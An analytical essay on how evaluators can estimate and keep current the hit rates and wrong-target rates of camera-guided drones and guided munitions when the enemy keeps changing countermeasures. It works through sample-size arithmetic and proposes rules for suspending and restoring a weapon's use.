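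Camera guidance doesn't depend on the satellites and radio that made these weapons vulnerable, so it won't necessarily lose effectiveness at the same rate. But it has its own weaknesses. Bondar reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition software because decoys and camouflage keep changing. Developers can distribute new software faster than a factory can redesign a shell, which should shorten the periods when the weapons perform poorly. Faster updates may also give the enemy a reason to change methods more often.

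### When an estimate expires before it is complete

To estimate a hit rate *p* to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 / 0.1)²

comparable engagements. That is 96 when *p* is 50% and 61 when it is 80%. "Comparable" means the same version of the weapon, the same kind of target and the same countermeasures.

A force that carries out *k* comparable engagements a week needs 96/*k* weeks to complete the estimate. If the enemy changes methods every *L* weeks, the estimate is out of date before it is complete whenever *k* is less than 96/*L*. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes innovation cycles in Ukraine as lasting weeks, not months or years. Six weeks is an illustrative value for *L*.

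| Comparable engagements per week | Weeks to complete the estimate | Weeks left before the enemy changes methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | none |
| 16 | 6 | none |
| 32 | 3 | 3 |
| 96 | 1 | 5 |

This assumes that counting starts on the day the enemy adopts a new method. It usually starts later, because somebody has to notice the new method first.

Large armies reach these numbers only by pooling attacks made under different conditions. Suppose units attack with 200 drones of one type each week, against four kinds of target and five kinds of countermeasure. Each of the 20 combinations then averages ten attacks a week, and estimating them separately would take almost ten weeks. The Excalibur study averaged about 77 shells a week across three fronts. Pooling the fronts would have given an estimate in nine days, but a typical front alone would have needed nearly four weeks.

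Combining results from before and after the enemy changes its methods is worse than waiting for more data. If a drone hits 70% of the time in its first 50 attacks and 10% in the next 50, the combined hit rate is 40%, which is wrong for both periods.

Gradual decline causes a similar error. If the hit rate falls by *d* points a week, an average over the last *T* weeks overstates the current rate by about *dT*/2 points. Excalibur's hit rate fell 49 points in about 30 weeks, or 1.6 points a week. With 25 comparable engagements a week, the two sources of error are as follows.

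| Weeks of data | Margin of error from chance | Overstatement because the data are old |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±10 points | 3 points |
| 8 | ±7 points | 7 points |
| 16 | ±5 points | 13 points |

Sixteen weeks of data produce the narrowest interval, but the current hit rate is well outside it. More road miles nearly always improve an estimate as long as the software and the streets stay the same, but when an enemy adapts, old data should quickly be given less weight, which limits how precise the estimate can be.

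When the enemy adapts, the rate of unintended engagements is the hardest to measure. Combat experience can track a changing hit rate reasonably well, but it can rarely track a changing rate of rare and serious mistakes. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of attacks hit the wrong target takes about 300 comparable attacks without an error. At 25 attacks a week, that takes 12 weeks, which is two full cycles of enemy adaptation in this example, and it assumes that someone checked all 300.

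### Keeping the figures current

The simplest remedy is to give dates and conditions with every hit rate. A commander who reads "62 hits in 90 attacks on vehicles, 1 to 21 May, with jamming but no known decoys" can judge whether the figure still applies, which isn't possible with "70% effective" alone.

Some proposals partly address this problem. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard record of each system's tests, training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. A record completed before purchase would soon be out of date as the enemy adapted, so it would need regular updating. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, recommend testing throughout a weapon's life and gradual fielding within clearly defined limits, which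 suits a changing enemy better. Grouping results by countermeasure has drawbacks too. Units often can't tell whether a lost drone was jammed or broke, and a leaked table of failures would show the enemy which countermeasures work. Independent evaluators with security clearance could use such records, but the public will probably not see them.

Evaluators could also measure how long a weapon takes to recover after a new countermeasure appears. Suppose a drone hits 70% of the time for eight weeks, then a countermeasure cuts that to 10% for the four weeks engineers need to restore it. Its average over the cycle is 50%. Raising the peak hit rate to 80% would lift the average to 57%, while cutting the repair time to one week would lift it to 63%, so a buyer who compared only peak hit rates would choose the smaller improvement.

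Recovery times are hard to establish from the published figures. The JDAM had improved guidance about three months after its introduction, but its performance declined again within two months. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2% to 89.9% between December 2025 and March 2026, though no one knows how much of the increase was recovery from a particular Russian change. Excalibur's performance did not recover during the period studied.

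A rule for suspending a weapon's use needs far less data than a precise estimate of its hit rate. Suppose a weapon normally hits 70% of the time, and its users agree to stop and investigate if it scores three or fewer hits in any block of ten attacks. If the hit rate hasn't changed, this happens in about one block in 94. If the rate has collapsed to 10%, it happens in 99% of blocks, so the users would almost certainly know after ten attacks. The rule is poor at catching small declines. A drop to 60% would trigger it in only about one block in 18, but discovering a decline late does an army less harm when the decline is small.

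One confirmed attack on the wrong target should be enough to restrict the weapon until somebody understands the cause. Waymo similarly recalled 3,791 cars after one of them drove into a flood. Soldiers may reasonably object that this would leave them without a weapon they need, and an enemy who learned of the rule might stage an incident to trigger it. Both are reasons to prefer a partial restriction, such as limiting the weapon to areas without civilians, to complete withdrawal.

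A suspension also has to specify how the weapon returns to use. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Army kept its Patriot batteries on standby so they could not fire automatically. A little over a week later, one of them picked up what looked like an incoming missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, apparently without realising that it was still set to fire automatically. It fired at once and killed the pilot of the American F/A-18.
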